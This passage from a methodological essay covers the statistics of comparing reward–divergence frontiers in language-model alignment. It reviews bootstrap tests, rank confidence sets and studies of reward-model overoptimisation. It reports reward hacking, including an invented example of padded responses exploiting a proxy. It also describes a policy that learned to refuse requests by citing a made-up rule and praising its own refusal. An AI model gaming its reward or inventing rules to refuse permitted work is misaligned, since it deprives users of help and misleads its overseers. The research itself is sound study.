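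The 56% is the share of bootstrap resamples in which A leads at all five budgets, not the probability that A dominates, and its interpretation depends on the design. For two methods with identical estimates, the share is 3% if results at the five budgets are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. If A is far ahead at four budgets and the true curves touch at the fifth, the share averages about 50% regardless of the number of seeds. Requiring a share of 95% is at least as strict as the large-sample intersection–union test, because A cannot lead at all five budgets more often than it leads at its weakest one. With few seeds, however, the bootstrap understates the noise.

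### Confidence sets for ranks

With more than two methods, a table usually ranks them from first to last. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2024) shows how to measure the uncertainty in each rank. To find a method's possible ranks, one builds simultaneous confidence intervals for its difference from each of the others. Its best possible rank starts at first and drops one place for each rival that is clearly better. Its worst possible rank starts at last and rises one place for each rival that is clearly worse.

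Suppose four methods have mean rewards of 1.50, 1.42, 1.38 and 1.10 at a divergence of 5 nats, each with a known, independent standard error of 0.05. The differences between one method and the other three have a simultaneous 95% margin of about 0.17. Each of the top three methods is clearly better only than the last, so its rank could be first, second or third. The last method is clearly worse than all the others, so the confidence set for its rank contains only fourth place.

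Mogstad and colleagues distinguish three types of confidence set for ranks. A marginal set covers the rank of one method chosen in advance. Simultaneous sets cover the ranks of all methods at once, so they suit a full leaderboard. The third type lists every method that could be among the best τ, and for τ = 1 it would usually contain the first three methods in this example. They also show that bootstrapping the ranks directly does not give the nominal coverage when there are more than two methods.

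Mogstad and colleagues applied their method to neighbourhood rankings used in an American housing experiment. Researchers had helped families move to neighbourhoods that ranked in the top third of their county for children's upward mobility. Despite their rank, these neighbourhoods did not have statistically significantly higher mobility than the rest. By contrast, the top and bottom places in an international ranking of school results were fairly certain.

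*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) computes confidence sets for ranks using only the estimates and their covariance matrix. It allows the estimates to be correlated, so it suits methods scored on the same prompts. But it relies on large-sample normality, so with five seeds per method the confidence sets will tend to be too small.

Rank sets do not solve the problem of crossing curves. A method's rank at 5 nats does not determine its rank at 10, and a rank based on the average reward hides any crossing. One can calculate rank sets at several budgets, using one margin that covers every pair of methods at every budget. If a method's set is {1} each time, it leads all its rivals at the tested budgets.

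### The uncertainty of a whole front

Engineers who optimise two quantities at once can describe a random front without first reducing it to its values at fixed budgets. *Stochastic Multi-objective Optimization on a Budget* (Pandita, Bilionis and colleagues, 2017) uses an attainment function, which gives the probability that the front reaches or passes each point on the plot. Suppose five repeats of a sweep reach gains of 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 within 5 nats. A gain of 1.7 at 5 nats then has an estimated attainment of 60%, because three of the five repeats reached it.

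Joining the points with 50% attainment gives a median front, and the 10% and 90% contours show how widely the fronts vary. Pandita and colleagues also calculate a typical front, the contour that encloses the same area as the fronts do on average. They map the probability that each point lies between this typical front and a random one. The map shows where the front is most uncertain, so an experimenter could use it to decide where to add runs.

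They applied the method to steel wire manufacturing and obtained the probabilities from a statistical model of the process. An alignment researcher could estimate them from repeated sweeps, but with five repeats each estimate can take only six values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The contours are pointwise, so they do not form a simultaneous band. If A's median front lies above B's, the typical sweep does better with A at each budget, but this does not test whether A dominates B.

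Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Random Pareto front surfaces*, describe a front by drawing rays from a reference point and measuring the distance along each ray to the front. A random front then gives a random length at each angle, with a mean, a variance and correlations between angles. On a reward–divergence plot, the rays would run up and to the left from a point with high divergence and low reward. This treats errors on both axes together, whereas the height of a step-shaped frontier at a fixed KL can jump when a run's KL changes slightly.

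Changing the reference point changes the ray lengths and the mean front, but not the quantiles, because a point's attainment is the probability that the ray through it is long enough to reach it. Attainment contours are therefore the safer summary to publish.

In the most formal recent work, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study a different trade-off, between an algorithm's accuracy for two groups of people and its fairness between them. They test whether a given algorithm lies on the frontier of what is achievable, and build a confidence set for the whole frontier from the points that such a test does not reject. Their main tool is the support function, which measures how far a convex set extends in each direction.

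They do not consider reward and KL, but in that setting the support function gives the maximum of the usual training objective, which is λ log Z for each prompt. The function measures how far the convex set of points that policies can reach extends in the direction that weights reward by 1 and divergence by −λ. A trained model falls short of the maximum by a different amount for each λ. Its inefficiency score is the smallest of these shortfalls, which is zero on the best possible frontier.

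Testing whether the shortfall is exactly zero is difficult because the statistic's usual large-sample distribution collapses when the algorithm is on the frontier. Liu and colleagues restore it by weighting the observations at random. An observation that counts 1.5 times in estimating the frontier counts 0.5 times in estimating the algorithm's position, and vice versa. They prove that a bootstrap then gives valid critical values in large samples, though the test loses some power to detect small shortfalls.

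The test's null hypothesis is that the algorithm is on the frontier. Failing to reject it is weak evidence that the hypothesis is true, just as failing to reject dominance is weak evidence of dominance. The test also compares one algorithm with the best achievable frontier, so comparing two training methods would require a separate test of the gap between their frontiers, either of which may be non-convex.

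## Does a higher frontier mean a better aligned model?

A higher frontier doesn't necessarily mean a better aligned model. A method that passes every test of dominance may still lead only on the particular score and divergence measure used. If the scorer rewards the wrong qualities, or if KL divergence doesn't reflect what the model has lost, more seeds and prompts will make the comparison more precise, but it will still be misleading.

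### Proxy and gold frontiers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the gap between proxy and gold reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as gold reward. They had this model label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-N, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

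As divergence grew, proxy reward kept rising, but gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how steeply gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-N curve peaks at a gain of 1.25 at 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several. They chose the best-of-N formula using only results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), but it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

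Gao and colleagues also trained with several KL penalties. A penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence, so on an ordinary frontier plot the penalised version would look better. Gold reward at the same divergence did not measurably improve. It depended only on how far the model had moved, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

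DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β and three model sizes. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew. Models with loose KL constraints often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than either formula, although the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

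### What later studies confirmed and revised

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with GRPO, newer models and a much larger gold judge. When the training judge scored without reasoning first, every policy eventually over-optimised. Larger judges delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

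*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that, with an ordinary proxy reward, PPO performed much better with KL regularisation than without it. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding about the penalty, but both can be right. If a penalty works like early stopping, it improves the final model whenever training would otherwise continue past the peak in gold reward, but it doesn't raise the gold reward available at any given divergence.

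In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, even though 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward by the end of training was not matched in gold reward. They trained small models with three seeds for each pairing of policy and proxy, and used the average of two reward models as gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, gold reward ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties. This evidence is weak because the runs with stronger penalties had one seed per setting. A plateau can also make a frontier comparison misleading, because the proxy frontier keeps rising.

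The amount of preference data limits how much divergence is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy can gain more gold reward than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the divergence budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, that happens at 6.4 nats, and ten times as much data would move it to only 8.7. Nobody knows p for a real model, so the result shows how slowly the useful range grows rather than where it ends.

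Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward grew roughly in line with √log M, which explained 95% to 99% of its variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of the reference policy's responses, but did not test models trained by reinforcement learning.

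### Why the high-divergence end is the least trustworthy

The proxy's error on a response, e, is its proxy reward minus its gold reward. The optimal policy for the proxy is the optimal policy for gold reward at the same λ, with each response's probability multiplied by exp(e/λ) and then rescaled. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that these factors determine how much gold reward is lost. λ is the slope of the best possible frontier, so it is small where divergence is high. Before rescaling, an overestimate of 0.5 multiplies a response's probability by 1.6 at λ = 1 and by 148 at λ = 0.1.

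In the following invented example, plain responses have a reward of 0 on both scales and good responses have a reward of 1 on both. Padded responses have a proxy reward of 2 but a gold reward of 0. Each row after the first is the optimal policy for the proxy:

| λ | Plain | Good | Padded | KL | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
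| 1 | 34% | 58% | 8% | 0.17 nats | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 62% | 24% | 0.71 nats | 1.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 26% | 74% | 2.52 nats | 1.73 | 0.26 |

Padded responses are rare at first, so optimising the proxy helps. At λ = 0.25, the factor for padded responses is about 3,000, and gold reward is lower than it was before training.

Two methods can therefore swap places when the scorer changes. Suppose both end at 0.97 nats. Method A reaches the optimal policy for the proxy, with 59% good and 32% padded responses, while method B writes only good ones:

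| | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Method B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A leads B by 0.23 on proxy reward but trails B by 0.41 on gold reward. These values are exact, so more seeds would not change the order. A reward ceiling calculated with the same proxy would not reveal this disagreement either, because A lies on that ceiling and B lies below it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that the impact of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as λ falls. This is true of the probability factors, but not always of the lost reward. Suppose gold rewards and errors are independent and normal, both with a standard deviation of 1. At the same λ, the errors don't reduce the gold reward, but they double the divergence. At any given divergence, the policy achieves 71% of the best possible gold gain, so its shortfall grows from 0.59 at 2 nats to 1.17 at 8 nats.

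Gao and colleagues likewise show that independent normal noise cannot by itself make gold reward fall as proxy reward rises. Gold reward falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, as with the padding in the example. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also argues that the shape of the curve depends on how an imperfect proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

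### Does KL divergence measure what a model has lost?

Suppose a model learns to open every answer with a greeting that the reference policy used one time in a thousand, and is otherwise unchanged. Its divergence is 6.9 nats, although it has lost no ability. Another model learns to refuse every arithmetic question, when the reference policy refused one in a thousand. If arithmetic makes up 1% of the prompts, its average divergence is only 0.07 nats.

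However, changes of style can be harmful. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier and shows that learning the style of a new task can disrupt the classifier's previously correct predictions, even when every training example is correct.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve gold reward and to over-optimise. Best-of-N looked much better at a given KL, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. The researchers advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised, because some changes to a model raise KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward.

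The case for KL is that it predicts forgetting better than the alternatives. In the toy image task from *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(π ‖ π₀), the order used on frontier plots, explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, nearly as much as the opposite order. Measures of change in the model's weights or internal activations explained only 34% to 58%. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar link in language models. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, models that had moved further from their starting point had lower safety and helpfulness rewards. Larger models lost less, so a nat of divergence does not correspond to the same loss of reward in every model.

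Two replies found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, so a straight line in KL explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. It estimated KL from only 100 examples, which would add noise and weaken the correlation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) describe a counterexample in which a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than a supervised one, despite a larger KL from the original. The result comes from a single three-billion-parameter model, and its reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the two methods had different starting points.

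The theoretical guarantee is also weak at the divergences on most frontier plots. For a task scored by accuracy, Luo and colleagues prove that accuracy falls by at most √(KL/2), where KL covers whole responses to the old task's prompts, in the order KL(π₀ ‖ π). At 0.02 nats, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound is 100 points, the largest loss possible. KL is therefore a reasonable guide to forgetting among similar runs of one model, but a poor basis for comparing different methods or models.

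### Scoring with other reward models

The simplest check on a proxy is a held-out scorer, one not used for training or choosing checkpoints. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data. The models disagreed on unfamiliar data, especially when they came from different pretraining runs, and policies trained against them became highly tuned to the specific reward model used in training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found substantial disagreement even among ten reward models trained on the same data, which constant offsets between their scores did not explain.

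Gains are often smaller under a held-out scorer, and smaller gains take more seeds to detect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the average improvement over three seeds was 10.8 points under one judge and 6.1 under another. If seed noise is the same under both judges, detecting the smaller gain takes about three times as many seeds. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also reports a smaller gain when the reward model used for evaluation has preferences that differ more from those of the model that guided the responses.

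The held-out scorer should come from a different model family. Wang and colleagues found that reward models rated responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, which could decide a close comparison between models from different families.

Even an independent scorer can give high scores to bad responses. When Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reason before scoring, gold scores kept rising. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that one policy had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal. That policy also beat a strong baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by a different model.

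Using several reward models makes it possible to treat the choice of scorer as another source of random variation. If R reward models score the same runs, the variance of the gap between two methods is approximately:

variance of the gap = 2σ²/S + τ²/R

Here S is the number of seeds per method, σ is the standard deviation across seeds, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gap across reward models. With five seeds per method and σ = τ = 0.1:

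| Reward models | Standard error | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.20 |

Someone who uses one reward model and ignores τ would report a standard error of 0.063 and expect to detect a gap of 0.18. Those figures are correct for a claim about that reward model, but not for a claim about reward models in general. More seeds cannot bring the standard error for the general claim below 0.1. The last column also treats τ as known, but an estimate of τ from only three reward models would be poor.

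Reward models that share pretraining also share errors. If the correlation between their gaps is 0.5, ten of them give a standard error of 0.097 instead of 0.071. Averaging reward models during training has a similar limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the policy's gold reward approaches the ideal as reward models are added, but only if their errors average to zero. Wang and colleagues used the lower of two scores from different model families as the reward. The trained model's win rate was 61%, compared with 67% for a single proxy.

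The reward model used for *training* can vary too. Suppose an experimenter has one held-out scorer and runs each method five times. If all ten runs use the same training reward model, and the true gap varies across training reward models with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is again 0.118. Using five training reward models, with one run of each method on each, reduces it to 0.077. This requires no extra policy training, but the experimenter has to train four more reward models.

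### Capability tests as a second cost

Capability tests measure lost abilities directly, so an experimenter can report those losses alongside KL. One of Wang and colleagues' models answered 35% of factual questions correctly before reinforcement learning and an average of 2% afterwards. The trained model usually explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Neither the proxy reward nor the average KL would have revealed this loss.

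These tests need many seeds because they have to show that a loss is small. Suppose two methods preserve an ability equally well, and the score varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. Showing with 80% power that one method loses at most 1 point more than the other takes about 50 seeds per method. Averaging seven such benchmarks with independent noise would reduce this to about 7 seeds per method. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* likewise reports that single benchmarks vary far more across seeds than its seven-benchmark average. But averaging can hide a serious loss, because a 7-point drop on one benchmark lowers the average by only 1 point.

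As with dominance at several budgets, requiring a method to pass several tests reduces power. If a reward test and a capability test each have 80% power and independent errors, a method that should pass both will do so 64% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 35% more seeds. With the original number of seeds and five capability tests alongside the reward test, the chance of passing all six falls to 26%, so it helps to choose a few important abilities before training begins.
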